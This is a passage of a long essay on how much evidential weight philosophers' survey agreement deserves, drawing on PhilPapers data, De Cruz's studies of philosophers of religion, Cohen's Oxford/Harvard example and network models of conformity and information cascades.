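If a few temperaments or backgrounds determined what philosophers think, their answers to different questions should fall into large groups. Bourget and Chalmers looked for such groups with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers on which respondents differ most. The first component explained 12.3% of the variance in 101 answers. It roughly combines the belief that reason is an important source of knowledge with realism, especially about morality. The second, which may reflect a favourable attitude to science, explained 8.8%. If the answers were unrelated, each component would explain only about 1%, so philosophers' views are somewhat correlated.

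Single answers are weaker predictors. A philosopher's answer on whether God exists accounts for 3.5% of the variance in the other answers, and no other single answer accounts for more. Ten well-chosen answers together account for 11.9%. Bourget and Chalmers found many small clusters but no large ones, and they warn that these results depend heavily on which questions the survey included.

James was therefore partly right that certain opinions go together, but temperament need not be the reason. Sometimes one view supports another. Theism correlates at 0.72 with the view that a designer fine-tuned the universe for life, and at −0.52 with physicalism, which is hard to combine with belief in a non-physical god. It is less obvious why philosophers who think abortion is impermissible tend to be libertarians about free will (0.44), though religion may lead them to both views.

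Most philosophers accept atheism and most accept physicalism, but these are largely the same people, so the two majorities may not be separate pieces of evidence. If a mistaken attitude to science lies behind both views, the majority is probably wrong about both.

### Oxford and Harvard

In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives an example of how training can shape a view. In 1961 he could have done graduate work at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether any given claim was analytic or synthetic, and came to enjoy doing so. In his second year he read Quine's attack on the distinction. He did not want Quine to be right, but he worked hard at the arguments and decided they were not good.

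Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly rejected the analytic/synthetic distinction. He could not believe this was an accident. Students at Harvard and Oxford had each heard one side's reasons in person, from teachers they knew and admired. So he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

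This is one man's impression, and some students may have chosen Harvard because they already admired Quine. But Cohen's own choice of where to study had nothing to do with the distinction, so his view is hard to explain by the opinions he arrived with.

Cohen found this disturbing because he thought it irrational to prefer one belief to another unless you can justifiably think your grounds for it are better. People raised to believe that the earth is round can think this because their evidence is overwhelming, even if they would have believed it flat after a different upbringing. Cohen doubted that he could think this about his own belief. He may have learned a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than he would have at Harvard, but students at Harvard presumably learned an equally deep case against it.

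*Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post about Cohen's example, argues that the example needs more detail. If the Harvard reasons are just as weighty when considered impartially, and each side just knows its own better, Cohen should lose confidence in his view. But he can't tell how weighty those reasons are from the fact that he might have gone to Harvard. He would have to examine them, as he did when he read Quine, though perhaps with some bias towards what he had already learned.

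### The debunking argument

Cohen was asking what he himself could rationally believe. A similar argument threatens the use of philosophers' opinions as evidence:

1. A factor such as temperament or training causes a philosopher to hold a view.
2. The factor would have had the same effect whether the view was true or false.
3. If so, the philosopher would have been just as likely to hold the view if it were false.
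4. So the fact that the philosopher holds the view is no evidence that it is true.

The conclusion is that the likelihood ratio is 1, which doesn't imply that the view is false. Someone who accepts this conclusion can still find good arguments for the view.

Surveys give limited support to the first premise, because they do not show what causes what. Unhappiness may lead philosophers to doubt free will, but doubting free will may also make them unhappy. Yaden and Anderson also cite Roger White's point that finding a reliable cause of a belief does not necessarily help us decide whether to hold it. For example, the fact that a good teacher caused pupils to believe that 7 × 8 = 56 is no reason for them to doubt it.

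The second premise fails if the factor helps people to notice evidence. Nick Byrd's *Great minds do not think alike* reports that reflective philosophers were more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world, and unreflective ones were more likely to believe in God, even after he allowed for education and other differences. If reflective people make fewer mistakes in philosophy, as they do on the widget puzzle, these correlations are evidence for scientific realism and against theism. But people who resist a tempting answer to an arithmetic puzzle may not be much better at judging whether God exists.

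Theists could reply that a religious experience is itself evidence of God, so its strong correlation with theism does not debunk their belief. Cohen did not reject such experiences in principle, but he observed that Catholic experiences tend to happen in Catholic homes and Protestant ones in Protestant homes. This is a good reason to distrust what the experiences seem to reveal where Catholics and Protestants disagree, but it is a weaker objection to what the two groups' experiences have in common.

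The third premise assumes that the factor is the whole cause, and the weak correlations in these studies suggest that it rarely is. Suppose that temperament completely determines the views of 20% of philosophers, half of whom it inclines to accept a claim and half to reject it. The other 80% ignore temperament, and each has a 60% chance of accepting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Temperament would then have a correlation of about 0.2 with the view. The chance that a philosopher accepts the claim is:

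- if it is true: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.58
- if it is false: (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.42

The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, compared with 1.5 if nobody followed temperament. In a large group, such a factor weakens the evidence even less, because the people it pushes towards the claim cancel out those it pushes away. A profession with varied temperaments may be more trustworthy than one in which everyone has the same temperament.

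### Causes that everyone shares

A factor that nearly all philosophers share can be much more damaging, and surveys are least likely to reveal it. Suppose that 97% of philosophers have a trait that raises acceptance of a view from 30% to 70%, whether or not the view is true. Overall, about 69% will accept the view, most of them only because of the trait. Yet the correlation between the trait and the view will be just 0.15, or about 2% of the variance. Yaden and Anderson would probably have missed this correlation, since only about nine people in a sample of their size would lack the trait. If everyone had the trait, there would be no correlation to find.

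Cohen noticed the effect of his training only because students at Oxford and Harvard disagreed about the analytic–synthetic distinction. If Quine had taught somewhere else, students at both universities might have accepted it, and their agreement would have looked like a sign that the distinction was sound, even though the Oxford students would have been no more reliable.

Yaden and Anderson's sample was 78% male, 86% white and 84% left of centre. With effort, researchers can study the effects of these imbalances, because the profession includes some women, non-white people and people on the right. Right-leaning philosophers in the sample were more likely to be theists (0.32) and to reject physicalism (0.29), so a politically balanced profession might have smaller majorities for atheism and physicalism. But if religion leads people to the right, rather than the reverse, recruiting more conservatives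 would change the majorities mainly by bringing in more believers. A survey of philosophers cannot show how much their agreement depends on traits that all or nearly all of them share, such as having a human brain or having studied philosophy at a university, because it includes few or no people without those traits.

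## Whether specialists' agreement should count for more

No academic philosopher has studied all of philosophy. A philosopher of language who answers a survey question about God may be relying on a course taken twenty years earlier. If study improves judgement, specialists' answers should be better evidence than other philosophers' answers, and on some questions the two groups answer very differently.

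### Where specialists disagree with their colleagues

For each question in the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists in the relevant area with non-specialists. The table shows some of the largest differences, leaving out "other" answers. The last column shows the specialists' odds of giving the answer divided by the non-specialists' odds.

| Answer | Area | Specialists | Others | Odds ratio |
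|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a god | Philosophy of religion | 78% | 17% | 17 |
| A designer fine-tuned the universe for life | Philosophy of religion | 74% | 13% | 20 |
| Races are social categories | Gender, race and sexuality | 96% | 72% | 10 |
| Genders are social categories | Gender, race and sexuality | 95% | 72% | 8 |
| There are deep, objective facts about what exists ("heavyweight realism") | Metaphysics | 69% | 40% | 3.4 |
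| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Decision theory | 77% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Aesthetic value is objective | Aesthetics | 75% | 53% | 2.7 |

Most other differences are smaller. Among philosophers of mind, 67% supported physicalism, compared with 61% of everyone else. On free will, Bourget and Chalmers report no significant difference, so the legislator would probably get much the same advice from specialists as from the whole profession. But on abstract objects, which side is ahead depends on who is asked, since 64% of metaphysicians favoured Platonism, compared with 43% of other philosophers.

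### Study or selection

Religious believers quickly noticed a similar gap between philosophers of religion and other philosophers in the 2009 survey. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) took it as clear evidence that the philosophers who best understand the arguments for theism are far more likely to accept them, and concluded that most other philosophers are too confident in atheism. The obvious alternative explanation is that people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the philosophy of religion.

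We can calculate how strong this selection would have to be to produce the whole gap. If nobody ever changed their mind about God, the ratio of theists' odds of entering the field to atheists' odds would be:

(0.78 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 17

The survey's totals imply that roughly 29% of theists specialise in the philosophy of religion, compared with 2.4% of atheists, so theists are about 12 times as likely to be in the field. The ratio of odds is somewhat larger because specialising in it is fairly common among theists.

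That preference is strong but believable. De Cruz points out in *Religious disagreement* that the philosophy of religion is a central area of research for someone who thinks theism is true. Someone who thinks it false may find the subject about as important as the philosophy of music or sports.

### What philosophers of religion used to believe

The philosopher Helen De Cruz collected better evidence by asking philosophers whether their religious outlook had changed. *Religious disagreement* reports her survey of 518 philosophers and graduate students, conducted in late 2014. Theists made up 60.5% of the philosophers of religion and 15% of the other respondents. Only 17.6% of all respondents reported a significant change in their religious outlook since graduate school, so De Cruz concluded that self-selection probably explains the gap.

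The figures support this even on assumptions that favour the other explanation. About 24% of theists reported a change. Suppose that all of them had been non-believers, and that theists who specialised in the philosophy of religion had changed as often as other theists. Then about 46% of philosophers of religion would already have been theists when they began graduate school, three times the share among other philosophers today. However, the question did not cover changes before graduate school, when many of them first studied the arguments.

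In a second survey, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) analysed written answers from 139 philosophers of religion. Asked why they had specialised, 44% mentioned their religious identity, experience or upbringing, while 33% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Ten people, all Christians, wanted to defend or spread their faith. Twenty put their religion ahead of their philosophy, including one who would recheck any philosophical conclusion that contradicted the plain meaning of scripture.

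Seventeen respondents had lost their religious belief, often after coming across objections to theism as undergraduates, and 13 had gained one. Among the 118 who now called themselves theists, atheists or agnostics, 86 had been believers earlier and 85 were theists at the time of the survey. A large majority of the field therefore already believed before these changes of mind, which left the number of believers almost the same.

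People disagree about what these conversions show. Adriano Mannino, quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, used earlier figures from De Cruz to argue that philosophers of religion move away from theism on balance as they gain expertise, so atheists need not worry that most of these experts disagree with them. But Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objects that such comparisons must take into account that most respondents were theists. When most of a group are believers, more people can lose their belief than gain one.

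Rasmussen is right, and the correction reverses the result. Of the 86 earlier believers, 12 (14%) became atheists or agnostics, while 11 of the 32 earlier non-believers (34%) became theists.

The strength of the arguments for theism is only one possible explanation for these rates. Non-believers who choose to specialise in religion are probably more open to it than other non-believers. They also enter a field with many believers, and 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions. Christians who lost their faith may have moved to another area of philosophy, in which case the survey missed them and the 14% is too low. The 34% is also very imprecise, because it comes from only 32 people.

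Even at face value, the rates are too low to explain the gap. If they applied to a group that began with the same views as philosophers outside the field, the share of theists after study would be:

(0.17 × 0.86) + (0.83 × 0.34) ≈ 0.43

That is less than halfway from 17% to 78%. Selection therefore probably explains most of the gap, though study may explain some of it.

In another survey, De Cruz asked philosophers to rate the strength of arguments about God. De Cruz first thought the ratings mainly showed that theists and atheists prefer arguments for their own side. First Things' *arguments for believers* (2012) reports that, after a more detailed analysis, De Cruz came to think that specialising in the philosophy of religion also made a difference. Study could explain this, but so could a subtler kind of selection, because a theist who finds the arguments strong has more reason to work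 on them than one who believes on faith.

Historians of medieval philosophy might offer another test, since many of them know the classic arguments for God well but need not have entered their field to study them. *Trust the experts* (Feser, 2009) reports that 29% of specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy were theists and 41% were atheists. They were about twice as likely to be theists as philosophers in general, but much less likely than philosophers of religion. However, the percentages are consistent with a group of just 17 people, and religious belief may draw people to medieval philosophy too.

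De Cruz argues that prejudice is a less serious problem in the philosophy of religion than critics assume, because only 18% of the 139 respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. This is only mildly reassuring. Another 17% said their beliefs had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and myside bias would probably feel that way to someone who had it. The answers also depend on people's memories of what they once believed and why, and De Cruz expects philosophers to understate influences that make them look less rational.

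### Newcomb's problem and the effects of training

Few people have an opinion about Newcomb's problem before they study philosophy, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing decision theory, the study of rational choice, because they were already committed to taking both boxes. Some selection is still possible, since a student who thinks taking one box is obviously right, and whose teachers all call this a mistake, may decide to study something else. But training is a much more likely explanation of specialists' agreement here than it is for theism.

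The training may well give people knowledge. Decision theorists learn to distinguish what an action causes from what it is merely a sign of. Suppose a gene causes both a love of coffee and heart disease, and coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is a sign that you may get heart disease, but giving it up will not lower your risk. Many decision theorists think that people who take one box make the same kind of mistake as someone who gives up coffee to protect their heart. Taking one box is a sign that the million dollars is there, but it cannot put the money there, because the predictor has already acted.

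But understanding the distinction does not settle whether to take one box or two. Evidential decision theorists, who recommend the action that would be the best news, understand it and still take one box. So a course in decision theory might teach students knowledge of the distinction along with a habit of favoring causal reasoning that may only be a convention of the field.

Skill with formal reasoning does not seem enough to make someone take both boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks down the answers by field, shows that 43% of logicians at leading departments favoured two boxes and 26% favoured one, almost the same as the 43% and 28% among all philosophers there. Among decision theorists in the whole survey, the figures were 73% and 21%, though there were only 48 of them. Whatever moves decision theorists is apparently specific to their field. We would expect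 this if they were persuaded by a good argument that few others have studied closely, but also if they were following a local custom.

The post calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" because people who take one box end up richer. It tentatively suggests that philosophers less exposed to the culture of analytic philosophy answer more like the general public, who favour one box. Specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy did prefer one box, by 41% to 29%, but there were only 17 of them. The post admits that specialists in gender, race and sexuality do not fit the suggestion, because they strongly favoured two boxes.

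### How much weight specialists deserve

One reason to give specialists more weight is that they know the best versions of the arguments and the replies to them, while other philosophers may remember only a textbook version. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that agreement among philosophers depends on what they specialize in, so the majority for atheism may not be the kind of consensus that tracks truth. The experiments on the order of moral cases showed that expertise does not remove every bias, but specialists still deserve more weight if their answers depend more on the truth than other people's do.

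The result depends on how much more weight specialists get. By the survey's totals, theism would overtake atheism only if each philosopher of religion had about 13 times as many votes as any other philosopher. In List's formula, the right weight for a vote is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the voter's competence. If other philosophers had a competence of 0.51, specialists would need a competence of only 0.63 to deserve 13 votes each, but they would need 0.93 if the others' competence were 0.55. Nobody knows these figures well enough to say which side would win.

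The case for giving specialists' agreement extra weight is weaker when people choose a specialty because of views they already hold. If philosophers of religion are mostly theists because theists choose the field, giving specialists extra weight largely means giving it to people who were theists before they started.

Selection can also continue after people enter a field, because those who find its premises hopeless tend to leave. Keith Parsons, an atheist philosopher, announced in 2010 that he was giving up the philosophy of religion because he had come to regard the case for theism as a "fraud". The Immanent Frame's *Adieu to philosophy of religion?* quotes Julia Galef's discussion of his decision. She observes that the field is unusually likely to attract people with lifelong beliefs about its subject, who find it daunting to change their minds.

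Even a modest difference in who specialises can create a large majority. Suppose 200 students take a course and divide evenly over its central premise. If 20% of those who accept the premise go on to specialise, and 5% of those who reject it do, the field gains 20 supporters and five opponents. Then 80% of these new specialists accept the premise, although nobody has changed their mind, and the percentage would be the same if the premise were false.

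Most metaphysicians think there are deep facts to discover about what exists, perhaps because people who think such disputes are merely verbal have little reason to spend a career on them. Likewise, people who think beauty is only a matter of taste may not become aestheticians, and political convictions may draw people to the philosophy of race and gender. Specialists in logic, by contrast, are less attached to the standard theory than other philosophers are. Only 54% of them favoured classical logic, compared with 73% of other philosophers, perhaps because they know the alternatives better.

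Anyone who wants to give specialists' views more weight also has to decide which specialists are relevant. Bourget and Chalmers assigned the question about fine-tuning to the philosophy of religion, but it also depends on physics. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, only two of the 16 philosophers of physical science at leading departments who answered the question favoured design.

Bourget and Chalmers think there may be a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialization influences their views rather than the reverse. But they say their data do not directly show which way the influence runs, or whether specialists' opinions correlate with the truth. On the evidence so far, decision theorists have a better claim to extra weight on Newcomb's problem than philosophers of religion have on whether God exists. But that claim remains weak until someone can show that training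 in decision theory teaches more than the field's customary way of thinking.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could ask students for their views before their first philosophy course, when they choose a specialization, and some years later. The researchers would need to keep following people who change fields or leave philosophy, since those people may have studied the arguments as closely as those who stayed. If atheists who studied the philosophy of religion became theists much more often than similar atheists who studied something else, that would be some evidence that studying the field changes people's views.

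The people who answered both PhilPapers surveys are a poor substitute. They were already professionals in 2009, and only about 17 of them would be philosophers of religion if that specialty were as common among them as in the whole 2009 survey.

Even a long study of students would leave some doubt, because atheists who choose to study religion may differ from those who don't. A lottery would remove this problem. When too many students apply for a seminar on arguments about God, the department could draw names, and researchers could compare the winners with the losers a few years later. They would need more than 400 students in each group to distinguish reliably between conversion rates of 5% and 10%, so many universities would have to take part.

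A similar lottery could help show whether decision theorists' training mainly passes on their teachers' views. Departments could randomly assign students to teachers who favour taking one box or two, and give all the students the same readings. If most students ended up agreeing with their own teacher, the agreement among decision theorists would probably reflect who taught them. If most chose two boxes regardless of their teacher, the arguments would be a more likely cause.

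## Influence among philosophers and what the profession rewards

If decision theorists take both boxes mainly because their teachers did, 48 decision theorists are much weaker evidence than 48 people who each worked out the answer alone. Philosophers throughout the profession learn from one another and depend on one another for jobs and publications, so they may come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. But they also build careers by disagreeing, which may make the agreement that remains more trustworthy.

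### How many independent voices a survey contains

The calculation that favoured physicalism by a million to one treated 1,456 philosophers as fully independent. Statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent answers a set of correlated answers is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's answers, given the truth. Suppose r is 0.1. Two philosophers who are each about equally likely to choose either answer will then agree 55% of the time, instead of 50%. That seems a slight dependence, but its effect on a large group is drastic:

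1,456 ÷ (1 + 1,455 × 0.1) ≈ 10

If we shrink the margin of 344 votes in the same proportion, it falls to about 2.3. With a competence of 0.51, the likelihood ratio is then:

(0.51 ÷ 0.49)^2.3 ≈ 1.1

So the evidence for physicalism falls from 1,000,000:1 to about 1.1:1. This figure is approximate because the formula describes how much a group's average varies by chance, and it assumes that every pair of philosophers is equally correlated, which is certainly false. Still, the beta-binomial distribution, a common model of correlated votes, gives almost the same ratio.

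Surveying more philosophers would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective number cannot exceed 10. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the 1,456 philosophers count as only about 94 independent ones, and the ratio is about 2.4.

Correlation also explains why the vote was so much more lopsided than the model of independent voters predicts. With a correlation of 0.1, the result is less than one standard deviation from the prediction, so it would be unsurprising whether or not physicalism was true.

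The vote is still useful evidence if philosophers are good judges. With a competence of 0.6 and the same correlation, the likelihood ratio is about 2.6, enough to raise physicalism's probability from 50% to 72%. But nobody knows the correlation, and we can't infer it from one survey question, since independent philosophers with a competence of 0.62 could produce the same result as correlated philosophers with a competence of 0.51. To estimate it, we have to look at how philosophers influence one another.

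### How sensible people can mislead one another

People can follow each other into error without being lazy or timid. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people have all said "red", and you then draw two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out or outweighs your draw. The second person's announcement adds a little more support for red. The third would have said "red" whatever they drew, so their announcement gives you almost no evidence. You reasonably say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of the marbles drawn were blue.

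Economists call this an information cascade, and laboratory groups mostly behave as the theory predicts. Some participants trust their own draw over what the others announce, which helps later participants by giving them new information. Philosophers are less vulnerable than people who hear only announcements, because they also publish their reasons. A reader can examine the argument that convinced an earlier author, which is like seeing the marbles. But few philosophers do this outside their own speciality, where they may know little more than what most colleagues say.

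Groups can go wrong even when everyone shares all their evidence, as Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed with a model that he adapted from two economists. It works as follows:

1. Researchers know how often a standard method succeeds. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that a new method is better.
2. Each researcher uses the method that they think better and records the results.
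3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and updates their confidence by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat this until everyone uses the standard method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

If researchers all settle on the standard method when a new one is better, nobody tests the new one again, so they never discover their mistake. Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident in a new treatment. The two most confident researchers try it. The treatment really is better, but both get mildly disappointing results, which has a 16% chance. If all four researchers hear both results, their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and they abandon the treatment for good. If the most confident researcher had known only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident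 and would have kept testing.

In Zollman's simulations, researchers arranged in a circle saw only their two neighbours' results. They found the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. When the new method gave disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed methods in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable six-person network.

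### When fewer connections help

Zollman compared methods that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, which are extremely hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) repeated the simulations with easier problems. In groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%.

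Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting connections. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between methods, fully connected groups found the better method 99.12% of the time, and groups arranged in a circle always found it. But the circle groups needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer connections help only when the problem is hard, the group is small and each round brings little data.

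If the model applies to philosophers at all, they may well settle too early, because their biggest questions are hard and many of their specialist groups are small. Reducing communication is one remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that stubborn researchers, who keep testing an option that seems less promising, can also prevent a group from abandoning it too soon. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare several such remedies and find that improving accuracy often requires a great deal of resources.

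Philosophers are often stubborn. In his review, Zollman lists confirmation bias among the things that can help a group by keeping more options under consideration. This complicates Smith's argument from myside bias, because the bias may make individual philosophers less accurate while making the profession less likely to abandon a true theory. But it also slows agreement, and some of these ways of keeping options open can split a community into lasting camps.

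### The cost of wanting to fit in

Researchers in these models care only about which option is better. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2023) adds a wish to fit in. Its agents choose between two options, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 55% of the time. They also gain something for each neighbour who makes the same choice and lose something for each who doesn't. In random networks of ten agents who barely cared about conformity, everyone settled on the better option in 96% of cases and on the worse one in 4%. When the agents cared much more about conformity, everyone settled on the better option in 55% of cases and on the worse one in 44%, and the group split in the remaining 1%.

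Because the agents begin with no bias towards either option, we can turn these figures into likelihood ratios. If everyone in a group chooses the same option, the ratio in favour of that option is 96 ÷ 4 = 24 when conformity is weak, but only 55 ÷ 44 = 1.25 when it is strong. An observer who sees only the unanimous choice cannot tell which ratio applies.

Strong conformity also hid much disagreement. All the agents acted alike in 99% of cases, but in only about 16% did they all believe their action was the best one. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this with Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew that deliberately infecting people with mild smallpox protected them, but hesitated to do it in front of his English colleagues. Strongly conformist groups did worse when they had more options. With five, they found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as by picking at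 random, compared with more than 88% for groups with no tendency to conform.

Conformity did less harm in the model when the better option was much better, because agents then had more to lose by following the crowd. Philosophers have little to lose in this way, because accepting a false theory of mind does them little practical harm. Weatherall and O'Connor also cite an experiment in which paying people for correct answers made them conform less on easy tasks and more on hard ones, presumably because they were unsure about the hard tasks and hoped that others knew better.

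The metasurvey found, however, that philosophers often misjudge what their colleagues believe, which makes it difficult for them to conform to the majority. They probably know the views of people in their own department better. When Weatherall and O'Connor simulated two tightly knit groups with a single link between them, strong conformity left the groups with different choices in 25% to 50% of runs. Cohen's impression of Oxford and Harvard in the 1960s fits this pattern. If conformity is mostly local, it will produce firm agreement within departments and disagreement between them, and a majority across the profession only if many departments happen to settle on the same view.

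### What changes when people share arguments

Philosophers mostly share arguments rather than trial results. Each colleague's trial adds evidence, but an argument repeated by ten colleagues is still one argument, even if it feels like more. Zollman describes models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' and so count the same opinion many times. This gives the best-connected people too much influence. Two experiments found that group estimates did lean towards the first guesses of the best-connected participants.

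On the other hand, anyone can check an argument for mistakes, but no one can tell from a run of results alone that it is misleading. If each reader has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake in an argument, the chance that 100 independent readers all miss it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A well-connected profession is therefore safer than a fragmented one when people can recognise a mistake once someone points it out. But more readers will not help if the argument rests on a false intuition that they all share.

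Philosophers can also study a theory without adopting it. A physicalist can read a new argument for dualism, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model learn nothing about a method that nobody uses. Mistakes in philosophy therefore need not be permanent, as long as somebody still works on the rejected theory. Few people now work out the details of idealism, so any good replies to its critics may remain undiscovered.

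There are only a few models of communities that exchange reasons. In one that Zollman describes, whether communication helps depends partly on whether people are willing to share arguments against their own position. Philosophers readily publish objections, but mostly to other people's positions.

A newer model separates what people think a theory predicts from how strongly they support it. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and eight observed how its mass changed. When they shared only their beliefs about what each theory predicts, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each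 theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

As Frances emphasises, philosophers on opposite sides often agree about what each theory implies and what problems it faces. This model offers one reason why such agreement may not lead them to agree on the theories themselves. But sharing support worked in the simulation because the mass observers had the decisive evidence. A group that was confident for bad reasons could spread its confidence in the same way. Once the mass observers have swayed the gas observers, the agreement of all 16 agents is hardly better evidence than the agreement of the eight who saw the mass change.

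### A few departments and a few authors

Influence among philosophers weakens their agreement as evidence more when it comes from a few sources. In 2022, Hunter Wapman and colleagues found that, across all subjects combined, about 20% of institutions had trained 80% of the American-educated professors at American universities that award doctorates. Citations in philosophy are also concentrated. In 2013, the sociologist Kieran Healy examined two decades of articles in four leading philosophy journals and found that David Lewis had written about 6% of the roughly 500 works they cited most.

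Suppose 1,000 philosophers trained at 20 departments, 50 at each, and that their views have a correlation of 0.3 within a department and none between departments. Under the effective-number formula, they are equivalent to about 64 independent voices. If they had trained at only five departments, they would be equivalent to about 16. The number of departments matters only to the extent that students adopt their teachers' views. Large departments usually employ people who disagree, and a student who hears good advocates of both sides may end up more independent than one who hears a single view at a small department.

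Citations may be concentrated on Lewis because he wrote better papers than most people, or because readers who know what others are reading tend to read the same things, whatever their quality. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), communities of 100 AI agents chose from the same 114 scientific papers. Each community chose about 75 different papers on average without social information and about 53 with it. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets equal attention and close to 1 when one paper gets nearly all of it, rose from 0.75 to 0.84. Human readers may behave differently, but if philosophers do something similar, they share more of their evidence than the size of the literature suggests.

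### How rewards for dissent affect agreement

Smith defends philosophers' independence by citing the demand for original work. That demand rewards philosophers for dissenting, so it also affects how much evidence their agreement provides.

Suppose philosophers agree on a claim until a critic finds a damaging objection, and each critic has a 10% chance of finding one if the claim is false and a 2% chance if it is true. With five critics, agreement survives 90% of the time if the claim is true and 59% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If journals reward criticism enough that 30 people try, agreement survives 55% of the time if the claim is true and 4% of the time if it is false. The ratio rises to about 13, so agreement is rarer but much stronger evidence that the claim is true.

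That calculation depends on false claims being easier to attack than true ones. If clever critics can find an equally impressive objection to any claim, true or false, the ratio is 1 however many critics there are. The reward for dissent probably does strengthen the evidence from agreement that a definition has a counterexample, since anyone who could show that the counterexample fails could easily publish the result. It is doubtful that the reward strengthens the evidence from agreement on physicalism, because philosophers can nearly always find some premise to deny.

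Rewards for dissent also make the journals a poor guide to what philosophers believe. If 90 philosophers accept a view and ten reject it, but each supporter publishes one article on it and each opponent publishes nine, the literature will be evenly divided. Anyone who reads it will think the question is wide open. Surveys are less vulnerable to this distortion because respondents don't get jobs or publications for dissenting. So sceptics who argue that philosophers are unreliable because they disagree so much should measure that disagreement with surveys, not by counting the articles on each side.

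### Whether a few dissenters make agreement more credible

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that people outside a field should often trust a theory more if a few experts reject it than if none do, because we should expect unanimity from groupthink. He defines groupthink as nearly all the remaining experts uncritically adopting a view once a majority holds it.

In his example, we know that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and we think there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On his assumptions, the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 do, the evidence is about as strong as if 86 did.

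To see why, suppose groupthink has a 30% chance of producing complete unanimity and a 2% chance of producing exactly 95 supporters. If the theory is true and there is no groupthink, the chances are about 0.6% and 18%. False theories almost never win this much support without groupthink, so the likelihood ratios are roughly:

- for 100 supporters: (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.0057) ÷ (0.01 × 0.30) ≈ 3
- for 95 supporters: (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.185) ÷ (0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 900

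These huge differences come from assuming that experts are completely independent unless they succumb to groupthink. Real influence is usually partial. Not all philosophers conformed, since 556 rejected physicalism, but many of the 900 who accepted it could still have followed their teachers.

Rewards for dissent also weaken the argument, because a few dissenters are a good sign of independence only if they had no other reason to dissent. If about five in every hundred philosophers would attack any popular view to make a name for themselves, groupthink would tend to produce 95 supporters instead of 100. If it did so 30% of the time, the ratio for 95 supporters would fall from about 900 to about 60.

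Disagreement about other questions may be a better sign that a consensus is justified. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén argues that experts who disagree about many theories in their field deserve more trust about the ones they agree on. Experts who agree on an unjustified theory probably agree too easily, so we should expect them to agree on other theories too. If experts have a 90% chance of disagreeing about other theories when the agreed one is justified, and a 60% chance when it isn't, finding such disagreement multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the agreed theory is justified.

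This is encouraging for the few things on which almost all philosophers agree, such as that some adult humans are conscious, because philosophers obviously do not agree too easily. But Dellsén concludes that the experts' evidence justifies the agreed theory, which is not quite the same as the theory being true, and he limits the argument to questions with discoverable answers. Rewards for dissent are also a problem here. If philosophers disagree because disagreement gets published, they might disagree just as much in a field whose few agreements were unjustified.

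### Defending a view without believing it

A philosopher can defend an unpopular view for better reasons than ambition. If widespread disagreement makes it irrational to believe controversial philosophical views, a philosopher who defends such a view is either irrational for believing it or seems insincere for not believing it. To escape this dilemma, Barnett recommends insulated reasoning, which sets disagreement aside, and argues that philosophers can sincerely hold the views they reach this way without believing them.

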